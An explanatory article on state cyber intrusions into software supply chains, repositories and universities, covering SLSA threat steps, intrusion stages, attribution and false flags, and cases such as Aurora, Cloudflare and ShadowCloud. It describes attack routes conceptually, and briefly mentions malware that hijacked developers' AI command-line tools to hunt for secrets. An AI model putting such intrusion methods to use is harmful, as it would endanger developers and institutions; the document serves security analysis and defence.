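# State cyber intrusions into source-code repositories and research institutions

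## What are the targets, and what do states want from them?

A state cyber intrusion is a break-in to a computer system by an intelligence or military service, or by a group or contractor working for one. Many of the intrusions on public record targeted either the people who write software or the institutions that do research, including universities, research hospitals, national institutes and, more recently, AI laboratories. Both hold unpublished knowledge, and both are widely trusted. People let their computers install updates they have never read, and they open attachments from professors they know.

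Criminals carry out more cyberattacks than states do, as Microsoft reported in *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025), but state actors have widened their targeting of communications, research and academia. Microsoft (2026) listed compromise of the open-source supply chain among the most significant threats of the coming twelve months. Open-source software is code that anyone may read and reuse. A supply-chain compromise reaches its victims through software or a supplier they already trust.

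### From a developer's laptop to a user's machine

Suppose a small open-source library that other programs use to handle dates has two maintainers, the people with the right to change and publish it. One of them notices that the library miscounts leap years and writes a four-line fix. Within a day or so, the fix will run on machines whose owners have never heard of her.

*Threats & mitigations*, part of an industry standard called SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), splits this journey into nine steps and lists ways to alter the code at each. The standard is mainly about integrity, which SLSA's *Supply chain threats* defines as protection against tampering. That definition doesn't cover copying, so a company could pass every SLSA check and still have all its source code stolen. It therefore helps to ask separately, at each step, whether an intruder could read the code and whether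 an intruder could alter it.

The fix starts on her laptop, where the answer to both questions is yes. The laptop also holds her secrets, the passwords, keys and access tokens that let her into every system further along, which are often more valuable to an intruder than the code. In one recent case, a malicious program called "s1ngularity" hijacked the AI command-line tools on developers' machines and used them to search for secrets. It leaked about 2,000 secrets and 20,000 files from 225 victims, according to Microsoft (2026), which does not attribute the program to any state.

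She then sends the fix to the source-code repository, the store that holds the library's code and the history of every change to it. Her co-maintainer reads the four lines and approves them. Because the library is open source, an intruder gains nothing by reading the repository. In a company's private repository, reading may be the whole point. To alter the code, an intruder has to get a bad change past the reviewer or around him, and SLSA lists a good many ways to do that:

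- An intruder who controls two accounts proposes a change from one and approves it from the other.
- An intruder takes over an automated account that the rules exempt from review.
- An intruder wins approval for a harmless change and swaps in a different one before it enters the code.
- Someone with administrator rights switches the review rule off, adds the change and switches the rule back on.

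SLSA has no control at all for a change that looks harmless to a careful reader and isn't.

The next target is the build pipeline, the automated steps that turn source code into the finished program. An intruder here can add behaviour that appears nowhere in the source, so rereading every line of it would reveal nothing wrong. *Supply Chain Security*, by the security firm GitGuardian, recounts how attackers planted an implant at the American software maker SolarWinds that injected malicious behaviour during each build. Attackers can also compromise a build indirectly if it shares a machine with earlier builds, because a malicious build can leave behind a doctored tool that the next one picks up. Pipelines may also hold signing keys, and anyone who copies one can give a counterfeit file a valid signature.

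The pipeline uploads the finished library to a package registry, a public catalogue such as npm or PyPI from which developers download code. An intruder who has stolen the developer's upload token can bypass the repository, the review and the pipeline, and publish a different file under the library's name. SLSA rates this kind of attack "the easiest to pull off". The main defence is provenance, a signed record of which source and which build produced a file, but it only helps if the user's software checks it before installing the file.

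Last, a user's machine downloads the library. The user may download the wrong package because an attacker has registered a nearly identical name, or a name that matches one of the user's own internal packages. Some packages also run a script during installation, before the user's program starts, and that script can search the machine for secrets. The Shai-Hulud family of npm worms spread by stealing publishing tokens from machines that installed an infected package and using them to publish infected versions of other packages.

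Anyone who installs a date library is probably a developer, so an intruder who compromises the library can go on to compromise the software that developer writes. Every program that includes a compromised library is at risk, as is every library built with a compromised tool.

Copying code also leaves different evidence from altering it. Copying changes nothing in the product, so the victim has only its own logs to examine. An alteration goes out in every copy of the product, where a customer who looks closely enough might find it. After the 2025 intrusion at F5, a maker of networking products, outside reviewers concluded that the intruders had copied source code, but the reviewers found no evidence of tampering, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *F5 Security Incident*.

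### How a research institution differs from a company

Universities mostly can't list their staff and machines, which companies can do, at least in principle. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *The cyber threat to Universities* (2019), called the sector one of the most "open and outward facing" in culture and technology, and thought this openness was probably a large part of why universities succeed. But it also helps intruders, who can learn from staff web pages whom to write to and what to write about. Students and visitors come and go so fast that administrators struggle to close each account when its owner leaves.

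Many university networks contain smaller private networks that serve one faculty or laboratory, and the NCSC judged these more vulnerable where central staff have little oversight of them. The servers on them can also be old. After Google exposed a spying campaign against medical researchers in June 2026, UT Austin's *A hidden hand in the research lab* (2026) advised Texas institutions to look for servers that research groups had set up independently of central IT. The campaign involved REDCap, a survey and database tool that lets administrators keep old versions running beside the new one. *Public and Private Medical Community Targeted by China-Nexus Threat Actor* (Whitsell, McGuiness and Umair, 2026) reports that the intruders probed for those old versions.

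Denmark's Centre for Cyber Security (CFCS) warned in *The threat of cyber espionage against Danish research and universities* that hackers often try to break into a university's interconnected systems, such as email, because these may give access to research in many departments at once. A computing cluster that a dozen groups log into has the same weakness. Researchers also do some of their work from personal email accounts, which the university's security staff cannot monitor.

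The NCSC pointed out that separate networks let a university isolate its most sensitive research and leave the rest open.

Research and academia accounted for 39% of the account takeovers that Microsoft (2025) observed in the first half of 2025, and for 52% of attempts at password spraying, in which an attacker tries a few likely passwords against many accounts. Between December 2024 and May 2025, Microsoft saw signs of account compromise at 4,647 organisations in the sector, compared with 841 in services, the next most affected sector. But these figures include attacks by criminals as well as states, and they cover only Microsoft's own cloud customers. They are decent evidence that universities are exposed, but they only weakly indicate how much any government cares about them.

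Official assessments are better evidence of governments' interest. The CFCS raised its rating of the espionage threat to Danish universities from high to very high after 2018. Universities were slow to worry. When Jisc, which runs the British academic network, surveyed security staff in 2018, only one response mentioned state activity as a concern.

### What states want

The NCSC thought it highly likely that states break into British universities to benefit themselves rather than to harm Britain. Intrusion gives them a deniable way to get what they might otherwise seek through research partnerships, seconded students or investment. Across software and research together, the known cases suggest five aims:

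1. To copy code or research. The group behind the REDCap campaign, which Google tracks as UNC6508 and links to China, secretly forwarded itself emails that matched a list of defence, technology and medical terms.
2. To find flaws for later use. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that whoever copied F5's code could search it for zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before the maker has a fix, as The Hacker News reported in *F5 Breach Exposes BIG-IP Source Code* (2025).
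3. To alter software and so reach the people who use it, as at SolarWinds.
4. To use a trusted institution as a route to someone else. A group called Patchwork, which analysts tentatively link to India, used mailboxes it had already broken into to deliver a backdoor, in campaigns against 123 organisations in Pakistan, China and Sri Lanka, according to The Hacker News' *Patchwork Hackers Target 123 Organizations in Espionage Campaigns Using BADNEWS Backdoor* (2026).
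5. To get money. This is chiefly a North Korean aim. Microsoft (2025) describes a government that seeks revenue as well as secrets, partly through IT workers who take jobs abroad.

Outsiders usually have to infer an intruder's aim from what was taken, and the same material often fits more than one aim. A state can use a copied repository to imitate the product or to attack its users. A professor's email account provides both correspondence and an address that colleagues elsewhere will trust. Microsoft also suggests that attackers may use universities to practise techniques they intend to use on governments and critical infrastructure. This is a judgement about motive, which counts of attacks can't confirm or refute.

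Policy can also change what states seek through intrusion. In 2019 the NCSC saw a "realistic possibility" (a little under even odds on the British government's scale) that tighter scrutiny of foreign investment would push states towards intrusion by closing off one of the legal routes to the same research.

### The stages of an intrusion

Incident reports share a vocabulary, much of it from the *ATT&CK Matrix for Enterprise*, in which the American non-profit MITRE sorts intruders' methods into fourteen stages. Half a dozen terms are enough to follow most cases, and the invented example below uses them all.

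On 3 March an intruder exploits a known flaw in a file server that a battery laboratory set up years ago and forgot. This first step into the network is *initial access*. The intruder hides a small program on the server that starts again whenever the server restarts. This provides *persistence*, a means of keeping access. The program is also a *backdoor* because it lets the intruder back in and carries out commands. Every few hours it collects instructions from an ordinary-looking website that the intruder rents, and sends back results. That route is the *command channel*.

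In April the intruder finds a saved password on the file server. It belongs to a student who has graduated, but the account is still open and gives access to the university's computing cluster. Moving from the server to the cluster is called *lateral movement*. All summer the intruder copies test results to a cloud storage account, a little each night, which is called *exfiltration*. On 19 September a technician notices the former student's account logging in at four in the morning. The *dwell time*, from the start of the intrusion to its discovery, is 200 days. Closing the student's account would not remove the backdoor on the file server.

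An intrusion lasting 200 days would be very long for a criminal but not unusual for a spy. Kutscher's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the median dwell time was 14 days across the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025. The median was 122 days for both espionage and cases involving North Korean IT workers. Intruders using the BRICKSTORM backdoor stayed for nearly 400 days. These figures cover only detected intrusions.

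Evidence also disappears during a long stay, because old logs are deleted. Kutscher notes that keeping logs for 90 days is a standard policy. Under that policy, the technician's records would go back only to 21 June and would not cover the break-in in March or the move to the cluster in April. The university would know that it had an intruder but might never learn how the intruder got in.

Software flaws were the most common way in, at 32% of Mandiant's 2025 cases where investigators established how the attacker gained access. Voice phishing, in which the attacker telephones someone and talks them into giving access, followed at 11%. Email phishing had dropped to 6%. These figures include intrusions by criminals as well as states. The victim organisation was the first to spot the intrusion in 52% of investigations, up from 43% a year earlier.

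### Where the public evidence comes from

Almost everything the public knows about these cases comes from a party with a stake in them, and what each party can see differs.

Companies listed in the United States must tell investors about incidents that matter to the business. F5 detected its intrusion on 9 August 2025 and disclosed it in such a filing on 15 October, according to *F5 says nation-state actor breached internal systems, stole BIG-IP development files* (SiliconANGLE, 2025). These filings tend to be short and careful. Companies are legally answerable for what they tell investors, so their statements are fairly dependable but their omissions are hard to interpret.

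Some victims also publish their own accounts, and open-source projects often do so in great detail. Victims can draw on their own logs, but they may also write to protect their reputations.

Security firms supply most of the technical detail. Whitsell and colleagues, for instance, matched each step of the REDCap campaign to a stage in MITRE's catalogue and published file fingerprints so that other institutions could check their servers, but they did not name the victims. These firms mainly see attacks on their own customers, and they sell protection against the attacks they describe.

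Governments publish threat assessments, such as the British and Danish ones, along with advisories and orders. In the F5 case, CISA issued an emergency directive telling federal civilian agencies to list their F5 BIG-IP products and install the company's updates by 22 October 2025, according to The Hacker News. Officials may know things from secret intelligence that no company could know. Because that intelligence is secret, they often announce a conclusion without publishing the evidence.

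Indictments can be the most specific sources. Prosecutors name individuals, dates and employers, as American prosecutors did in 2018 when they charged nine Iranians with stealing from universities around the world. They must be ready to prove those claims in court. But the accused usually live in the country they allegedly worked for, which is unlikely to hand them over, so most of these cases never reach a trial where a defence lawyer could challenge the evidence.

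## How do investigators decide that a state was responsible?

Attribution is a judgement, held with some degree of confidence, about who carried out an intrusion. It involves several questions that are easy to confuse: whether the same people carried out several break-ins, where those people work, and whether a government pays them. A clue that settles one of these questions can be useless for answering the others.

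### Clues and how they mislead

Investigators usually start by linking intrusions. If files stolen from two companies went to the same server, one intruder probably stole from both. In May 2026, for example, VentureBeat connected two waves of attacks on developers because both sent stolen data to the same internet domain.

However, state groups increasingly use ordinary online services instead of their own servers. In August 2026, the South Korean security company AhnLab found North Korean, Chinese and Russian groups all using services such as GitHub, OneDrive, Telegram and Discord to carry commands and stolen data, according to IntelFusions' *State hackers lean on GitHub, Telegram and Discord* (2026). Traffic to GitHub, a site where developers store code, doesn't show which group is responsible. Intruders also take over each other's servers. British and American agencies reported in 2019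 that Turla, a Russian group, had used an Iranian group's servers for its own spying. An investigator who traced those attacks only as far as the server could easily have blamed Iran.

Reused malware has much the same strengths and weaknesses. TrendAI's *Earth Sirrush* uses recurring code to track a Russia-aligned group through four years of changing tools. But groups copy, buy and share malware. The Hacker News' *Three China-Nexus Espionage Campaigns Linked Through Sparrow Malware Ecosystem* (2026) reports that the security firm Check Point linked three espionage clusters to a single malware family. The clusters could be teams within one organisation or separate organisations that share a supplier.

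Working hours and language help investigators work out where intruders are, but neither shows who employs them. Timestamps show when people work, and stray text in a program or a folder name may show what language its author reads. Kaspersky, a Russian security firm, attributed an attack in southern Africa to the "Chinese-speaking" group APT41 with high confidence, but that label describes the group's language and doesn't name a government behind it. Language clues are also easy to plant. In 2017 WikiLeaks published the code of Marble, a CIA tool for disguising text inside malware, which included test examples in Chinese, Russian, Korean, Arabic and Farsi. WikiLeaks argued that the CIA could use it to frame others, though nothing in the code shows that the CIA ever did.

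Often the only public evidence of who the intruders worked for is their choice of targets. ESET's *APT Activity Report* (2026) calls the spying on Taiwan's semiconductor industry "consistent with long-running Chinese industrial espionage priorities". It is, but it also fits other explanations, such as spying for a rival chipmaker. Target choice is most convincing as evidence when the stolen material would be worth a lot to one government and almost nothing to anyone else.

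Human sources can directly connect an intruder to an employer. In February 2024 someone uploaded what appeared to be internal messages, sales material and manuals from i-Soon, a Chinese security contractor. Unit 42, the research arm of the American security company Palo Alto Networks, judged with high confidence that the leak was genuine and found links in it to earlier Chinese-affiliated campaigns. But leakers and informants have their own motives. They choose what to hand over, and they can include forgeries among the real documents.

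Devices seized from the intruders themselves are even better evidence. In April 2018 Dutch officers caught four Russians in The Hague with equipment for breaking into the Wi-Fi of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. One of their laptops had connected to networks in Switzerland, Brazil and Malaysia, and one man had kept a receipt for a taxi ride to the airport from a street beside a Russian military intelligence building. Investigators rarely get such evidence. More often they seize a rented server, which may have had several users, or a machine that the intruder had hijacked.

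### Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, as the Winter Olympics opened in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware knocked out the organisers' Wi-Fi and website and kept some spectators from printing their tickets. Analysts named it Olympic Destroyer and soon disagreed about who was behind it. Parts of it resembled the work of Lazarus, a North Korean group, and others resembled tools that analysts associated with China.

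The best clue pointed to North Korea. Microsoft's compilers add a small block of data, the Rich header, to each program they build, recording which tools built it. One component of Olympic Destroyer had the same Rich header as an earlier Lazarus program. Few analysts look at the Rich header, so it seemed unlikely that anyone had faked the match.

Kaspersky's researchers then compared the header with the rest of the program. The header described a compiler from the 1990s, but the code contained traces of a much newer one. Somebody had copied the header from the Lazarus program. This can't happen by accident, so Kaspersky announced in March 2018 that the attackers had planted a false flag, a clue meant to blame someone else.

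The discovery showed that the clue pointing to North Korea was forged, but not who had forged it. The evidence pointing to Russia came from the servers and domains linked to the attack. Andy Greenberg's book *Sandworm* (2019) recounts how Michael Matonis, an analyst at the security firm FireEye, started with a malicious document connected with the attack and followed related servers and domains to one that the FBI had already tied to the 2016 intrusions into American state election systems. In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, with the Olympic attack and others, and Britain blamed the GRU the same day. Russia had a motive, since the Olympic authorities had barred its team from competing under its own flag over doping. Russia denied involvement, and none of the six has stood trial.

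Any inconsistent detail can expose a forgery, including one the forger didn't think of. But the analysts who caught this forgery could examine the program itself, which someone who reads only a firm's summary can't do.

### Confidence levels and names

Agencies attach a confidence level to their judgements because the evidence is seldom complete. A 2018 guide from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence defines three levels. High confidence means the evidence puts the matter beyond reasonable doubt and leaves no reasonable alternative. Moderate confidence means the evidence is clear and convincing, with only a circumstantial case against anyone else. Low confidence means more than half of the evidence supports one conclusion, but there are serious gaps. The British government's scale of probability defines "almost certain" as at least 95%.

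Security firms borrow the same terms without a shared definition, so one firm's "high confidence" may be another's "moderate". Each rating also applies only to a specific claim. Unit 42 had high confidence that the i-Soon documents were real, which is a much smaller claim than saying a Chinese ministry ordered a given attack.

Investigators can also express doubt by making a less specific claim. In February 2026 Palo Alto Networks attributed break-ins at organisations in 37 countries to "a state-aligned group that operates out of Asia" but named no government, according to Axios' *Hackers breach 37 countries in ongoing espionage campaign* (2026). F5 also blamed a nation-state without saying which.

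The names are confusing because each one labels a threat cluster, which is a firm's grouping of intrusions that seem to share an operator, rather than the people behind them. Another firm, with different customers, draws the boundary differently and chooses a different name. Unit 42 calls the Asian group above TGR-STA-1030, and ThaiCERT's *Shadow Campaigns* (2026) gives UNC6619 as another name for it. Some clusters overlap only partly. Trend Micro found that its temporary cluster SHADOW-EARTH-054 had some network overlaps with one cluster tracked by Unit 42 and another tracked by the firm Elastic. Treating the three names as synonyms would attribute each cluster's victims to the other two.

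Some names for hacking groups include a judgement about who is responsible. Unit 42 explains that the letters STA in a name like CL-STA-1087 mean the operators are judged to be state-sponsored. Microsoft gives every North Korean group a name ending in "Sleet", so a headline that mentions "Sapphire Sleet" attributes the intrusion to North Korea before the reader has seen any evidence.

### ShadowCloud

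Investigators had unusually full records of one recent campaign because its operators misunderstood how GitHub works. Kaspersky disclosed the campaign as Operation ShadowCloud on 17 November 2026 and described two new backdoors, GitDoor and GraphDoor, on government Windows computers in Southeast Asia, Central Asia and Africa. It reported only possible links to Chinese-speaking groups, including FamousSparrow and CopperTurtle, according to Newzroom dot Africa's *Kaspersky says backdoors hidden in cloud tools can spy on government Windows* (2026). The British firm Sophos tracks part of the same activity under the name Bronze Sandcastle.

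*Шпионов выдал пекинский обед* (Antipov, 2026) describes how GitDoor, a backdoor on the victim's computer, received commands through public GitHub repositories. An operator uploaded an encrypted file containing a command. GitDoor checked the repository, ran the command and put the results in a private repository. The operators later deleted the command files in bulk, but Git, the version-tracking program on which GitHub runs, keeps earlier versions of a repository, including deleted files.

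The security firm Apiiro examined that history and published its findings on 2 December. The Hacker News' *GitHub Commit History Exposes 80,409 Espionage Commands From Chinese-Speaking Hackers* (2026) reports that Apiiro recovered 80,409 commands from 104 repositories, the earliest from November 2024, against victims in 23 countries. The operators requested 2,902 different files.

Each command has a timestamp accurate to the minute. The operators kept Beijing office hours, broke for lunch and observed mainland China's public holidays. They also worked on certain Saturdays that the Chinese government makes working days to compensate for long holidays. The hours alone would be weak evidence, because Taiwan, the Philippines, Malaysia and Singapore share Beijing's time zone. An intruder anywhere might also choose those hours because Taiwanese and Philippine victims had their computers on, but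 that fits badly with victims in Peru, where it was night. The holidays and Saturdays are much better evidence because that calendar is specific to mainland China.

Operators can fake the date on a commit, a saved change in Git, because it normally comes from the computer that made the commit. In May 2026, a campaign called Megalodon pushed malicious commits to 5,561 repositories in six hours, according to The Hacker News (2026). Phoenix Security's *MEGALODON_CI* reports that these commits carried a date in September 2001. PolinRider, a North Korea-linked campaign, rewrites developers' existing commits and keeps the original dates, according to ThreatRoundup's *PolinRider Has Poisoned 7,600 GitHub Repos, and Ethereum Steers It* (2026).

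At least one rough check supports ShadowCloud's commit dates. The operators requested half of the dated Philippine coast guard papers no more than two days after the date on the document, which would be strange if they had invented the commit dates. This check would not detect a clock set eight hours wrong, but a forger would have had to fake an office routine, including lunch breaks, for two years in files that he then deleted.

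The timestamps are good evidence of a staffed office on a mainland Chinese schedule, but they don't show who pays the staff. A ministry, a military unit, a contractor like i-Soon or a gang that steals documents to sell could all leave the same pattern. According to ThreatRoundup's *GitHub Kept Every Order* (2026), Apiiro concluded that the operators were an office team in mainland China, but it called this an assessment, not proof, and named no agency.

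The argument that the operators had a government customer is based on the information they sought. Five days before the leader of the Kuomintang, Taiwan's main opposition party, met Xi Jinping, they requested the talking points for the meeting. They also targeted military suppliers, diplomats and an Italian think tank, with separate teams for different regions. It is hard to think of a buyer for all of this other than a state, so state sponsorship looks likely, but the public evidence is not enough to identify their employer.

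A command in the log also does not prove that the action succeeded. On 17 November the operators uploaded an exploit for a known Windows flaw to a server they had reached through the Kuomintang repository. An Apiiro researcher told The Hacker News that the firm could not see whether the tool had run and described the episode as "not confirmed successful exploitation". Another victim built websites for about 20 of Donald Trump's clubs, but Antipov notes that the log shows no access to the Trump Organization's own network.

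The operators continued after Kaspersky published its findings, sending a new command to a Kuomintang machine 23 minutes later. GitHub had removed all 104 repositories by 25 November.

### Thefts by criminals and by persons unknown

The theft of a company's source code is sometimes espionage, but criminals steal code too, and in 2026 they did so on a large scale.

In May, an intruder copied about 3,800 of GitHub's own internal repositories using the device of an employee who had installed a poisoned version of Nx Console, an add-on for the code editor Visual Studio Code. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's official alert, *Security incident impacting GitHub internal repositories* (2026), names no culprit. SiliconANGLE's *GitHub confirms breach of 3,800 internal repos* (2026) reports that a criminal group called TeamPCP claimed the theft on a cybercrime forum and offered the code to a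 single buyer for at least $50,000. GitHub called the group's count of about 4,000 repositories "directionally consistent" with its own findings.

A boast on a forum is poor evidence by itself, since criminals exaggerate. But Sophos also recovered a backdoor from an affected machine that appeared to match malware from another attack attributed to TeamPCP. TeamPCP was therefore probably the thief, and since the sale was public, the motive was probably money. This evidence doesn't show where the code ended up, because a single anonymous buyer could be anyone, including an intelligence service.

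TeamPCP's backdoor checked public GitHub commits every hour for hidden commands. ShadowCloud's operators used the same basic idea, so the method is not a sign that a state was responsible. The importance of the victims is not a sign either, because TeamPCP had already compromised several widely used developer tools, and the European Commission was among those affected.

Less is known about who breached Meta. Kovacs (2026), in *Meta Says Hackers Took Code, Personal Data of 1,500 in GitHub Breach*, reported in October that hackers had used stolen credentials to enter the company's GitHub repositories and take source code and personal data. The personal data mostly belonged to employees in the United States. The method and the stolen material do not identify the culprit, since either a spy or an identity thief might want a list of Meta's engineers.

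In the far larger campaign of November 2026, attackers used 4,837 hijacked GitHub accounts to propose changes to 61,764 repositories and find out which ones they could alter. They then planted code that searched automated build systems for passwords and cloud keys. At least 1,835 repositories ran it according to TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack*, or at least 1,806 according to The Hacker News' *Attacker Used 4,837 Hijacked GitHub Accounts to Run a CI Secret Stealer* (2026). The attackers reversed their changes and deleted the logs, sometimes within a minute.

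TechRadar calls the attackers cybercriminals, which is a reasonable guess given the indiscriminate targeting, but does not establish who they were. The security firm Aikido, which reported the campaign, did not say how the attackers had obtained the accounts. It named the campaign wfx-loot, after the attackers' own words for their malware and what they took. StepSecurity's *WFX Phantom* uses the name "WFX Phantom" for what appears to be the same campaign, but neither name identifies who was responsible.

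GitHub's records often do little to help investigators identify an intruder. According to Datadog Security Labs, the records show the account and the type of access token behind a request but lack location data for some kinds of activity. If the account was stolen, it leads investigators to another victim rather than to the intruder.

### Objections and replies

Private firms make many of the public attributions, as Amazon did for npm attacks in 2026, and the accused governments nearly always reject them. Chinese and Russian officials regularly complain that accusers publish no proof. They can point to a principle agreed in 2015 by a United Nations group of experts from twenty countries, including China, Russia and the United States, that anyone who accuses a state of such acts should substantiate the charge.

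Accusers reply that publishing evidence can cut off their access to its source. The Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported in 2018 that Dutch intelligence had broken into the network of a Russian hacking group and into a security camera that filmed people entering its office. An agency that disclosed such access while still using it would risk losing it. This is a good reason for secrecy, but it means outsiders have to judge the accuser's record instead of the evidence. In *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* (2020), the lawyer Kristen Eichensehr proposed that governments publish enough evidence for others to check the claim against what they know.

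A second complaint concerns money and politics. In 2024 China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center alleged that American agencies and companies had invented the threat from Volt Typhoon, a group that they link to China, to win budgets and contracts. Academic critics make a more careful version of the argument. *A Tale of Two Cybers* (2021), by Lennart Maschmeyer, Ronald Deibert and Jon Lindsay, found that commercial reports concentrate on threats to wealthy, prominent victims and neglect attacks on civil society groups, which can't pay for protection. This badly skews which cases the public hears about, but an individual attribution can still be correct.

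The usual answer to the charge of bias, that firms and governments in different countries check each other, is reasonable up to a point. Kaspersky, a Russian firm, was first to report ShadowCloud and exposed a forgery that American prosecutors later blamed on Russia's military, although Kaspersky did not accuse Russia. *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026), from the FBI, CISA and the American National Security Agency (NSA), names a Chinese company, Integrity Technology Group, as having enabled the intruders. Agencies from seven countries, including Japan and Spain, signed it in October 2026, but allies share intelligence, so they may all be relying on one country's evidence. China also uses clues such as working hours when it accuses the NSA, so it can hardly dismiss those clues as worthless when others use them.

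Critics of attribution also point to false flags, since one planted clue fooled good analysts in 2018. Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan argued in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015) that attribution is a matter of degree, rather than either solved or impossible. They said the result depends on the investigators' skill, the time they have and the mistakes the intruders make.

In December 2014 the FBI blamed North Korea for an attack on Sony Pictures but published very little evidence, and several security specialists said publicly that they weren't convinced. More evidence came out almost four years later, when American prosecutors released a 179-page complaint against a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok. The complaint traced email accounts and malware shared between the Sony attack and others. North Korea said that Park did not exist, and no court has tested the complaint's claims.

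## What have state intruders gained by copying source code?

When intruders copy a company's source code, the company can usually work out roughly what they took. It seldom finds out what they did with it, so most claims about the damage are inferences.

### Operation Aurora

On 12 January 2010 Google announced that in mid-December it had detected an attack from China that resulted in the theft of some of its intellectual property. Google said the attackers had also targeted at least twenty other large companies. Adobe, the maker of Flash and Acrobat, disclosed an intrusion the same day. The security firm McAfee called the campaign Operation Aurora, after a folder name it found in the malware.

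The attackers used a zero-day flaw in Microsoft's Internet Explorer that let a web page take over a visitor's computer. According to John Markoff's report in *The New York Times* that April, a Google employee in China opened such a page by clicking on a link in an instant message. From there the intruders reached developers' computers at the California headquarters, and then a repository. In less than two days they took code from Gaia, the program that checked passwords for nearly all of Google's web services. Markoff's source was an unnamed person with direct knowledge of the investigation, and Google declined to comment on the details.

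McAfee found that the victims had done little to protect the systems that held their code. Many used a product called Perforce, which by default let strangers create accounts.

The intruders wanted more than code. Google said they had tried to read the email of Chinese human rights activists but had seen only subject lines and account details for two accounts. In 2013 *The Washington Post* reported, citing American officials, that the intruders had reached a database of accounts that Google was monitoring under American court orders. The database could have shown China which of its agents the United States suspected.

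Google said the attack came from China but did not formally accuse the government. An American diplomatic cable, which WikiLeaks released later in 2010, passed on a contact's claim that senior Chinese leaders had directed the attack. That claim is hearsay from one unnamed person. China denied involvement.

No publicly known attack has used the Gaia code. In *The Elderwood Project* (2012), Gavin O'Gorman and Geoff McDonald of the security firm Symantec made the best argument that Aurora's thefts helped with later attacks. They linked the Aurora group to a series of subsequent attacks that used zero-days in Flash and Microsoft products, four of them within a few months. They pointed out that finding so many flaws by taking finished programs apart is a lot of work, and that having the source code would make it much easier. The theory is plausible but unproven, since Adobe had said it had no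 evidence of losing sensitive data, and a well-funded team could have found the flaws without the source code.

### The NSA and Huawei

In March 2014 *The New York Times* and *Der Spiegel* reported, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had broken into Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker. The evidence of who was responsible is unusually good because it comes from the NSA's own documents. The NSA did not deny the operation, but said it did not steal trade secrets for American companies.

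The published documents contain no explanation of how the NSA got into Huawei's network. *Der Spiegel* reported that the operation, called Shotgiant, began in early 2009, and according to a 2010 presentation, the NSA still had access. The agency collected a list of 1,400 customers, training documents for engineers, the source code of some products and a large archive of email, including messages from Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei. One document includes a complaint that the agency had more data than it knew what to do with.

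According to the documents, the NSA wanted to find out whether Huawei had ties to the Chinese military. It also wanted to learn how to exploit Huawei's products, because many of the people it spied on used them. A Huawei executive remarked that American officials accused China of doing exactly this through Huawei.

The presentation states an aim, but it doesn't show that the stolen code helped the NSA achieve it. The agency seems to have had some ways into Huawei equipment before the reported break-in. A catalogue of its implants, which *Der Spiegel* published in December 2013, has entries for Huawei firewalls and routers that date from 2008.

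### Cloudflare

Cloudflare runs a network that carries and protects traffic for many websites. Its report *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, describes the intrusion almost hour by hour.

The intruders used Cloudflare credentials stolen in October 2023, when someone broke into Okta, a company that manages logins for other companies. Cloudflare tried to replace all of the stolen credentials, which numbered in the thousands, but missed four because its staff believed nobody used them.

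On 14 November the intruders began testing what they could access with these credentials. The next day they got into the internal wiki and the bug database, where they searched for words such as "secret" and "token". They read 202 of the 194,100 wiki pages, along with 36 bug tickets, some of them about Cloudflare's response to the Okta theft. On 16 November they created an account that looked like an ordinary employee's.

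The intruders returned to Cloudflare's systems on 22 November, installed a program called Sliver to keep their access, and reached the source code. They looked at 120 of the company's 11,904 repositories and packed 76 of them for download. Cloudflare couldn't confirm that the files had left its systems but assumed that they had. The intruders also tried and failed to enter a data centre in São Paulo that was not yet in use.

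At 15:58 on 23 November the intruders added one of the stolen accounts to an administrators' group. An automatic alert went off two minutes later. Their last known activity was the next morning, ten days after their first probe.

Most of the 76 repositories dealt with backups, remote access, identity and the running of the global network. Prince and colleagues concluded that the intruders were looking for a way into that network. A small number of the repositories held encrypted secrets, which Cloudflare replaced at once. It then changed more than 5,000 credentials, examined 4,893 systems and restarted every machine in its network. It also sent the São Paulo equipment back to the manufacturers and replaced it, even though they found nothing.

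No later attack on Cloudflare is publicly known to have used the code. This could mean that the code was of little use, or that Cloudflare had changed everything the code would have helped an intruder reach. After working with colleagues in industry and government, the company believed the intruder was a nation-state, but it named no country and published little of its reasoning.

### Microsoft

Russian intruders have read Microsoft's source code at least twice. The first time was during the 2020 SolarWinds campaign, when Microsoft was one of the customers that installed the altered program. Microsoft (2020) reported that one compromised internal account had viewed code in several repositories. The account did not have permission to change anything, and the company found no changes.

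The intruders began viewing source code in late November 2020 and were stopped when Microsoft secured the accounts in December, though they kept trying to regain access until early January. Microsoft (2021) wrote in its final report that in nearly all the repositories, they had opened only a few files, which they found by searching. From a small number of repositories, they downloaded code for parts of Azure (Microsoft's cloud service), Exchange (its email server) and Intune (which manages companies' phones and laptops). Some of the Azure code dealt with security and identity. iTnews' *SolarWinds hackers studied Microsoft authentication, email source code* stressed this because the same intruders had attacked the login checks on other victims' systems.

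The intruders' search terms suggested that they were mainly looking for secrets. Microsoft forbids developers to put secrets in code, and it found no working production credentials when it checked current and older versions of the repositories. The intruders may therefore have taken code that was not their main target.

The second intrusion, by a group Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, started in late November 2023. The American and British governments identify the group as the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. According to Microsoft (2024), the intruders used password spraying on a small number of accounts, sending the attempts through home internet connections so that they looked like ordinary traffic. They got into an old test account that did not require a second proof of identity.

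Midnight Blizzard used a test account to reach an old test application that still had extensive rights in Microsoft's main corporate systems. The group used that application to open employees' mailboxes to other applications that it controlled. It then read the email of senior executives and of security and legal staff, at first to find out what Microsoft knew about the group.

Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024 and announced a week later that it had no evidence of access to source code (Microsoft, 2024). In March it reported that the group was using information from the stolen email to get into other systems, including some source-code repositories (Microsoft, 2024). The January statement may have been true when Microsoft made it, since the intruders were still working through what they had taken.

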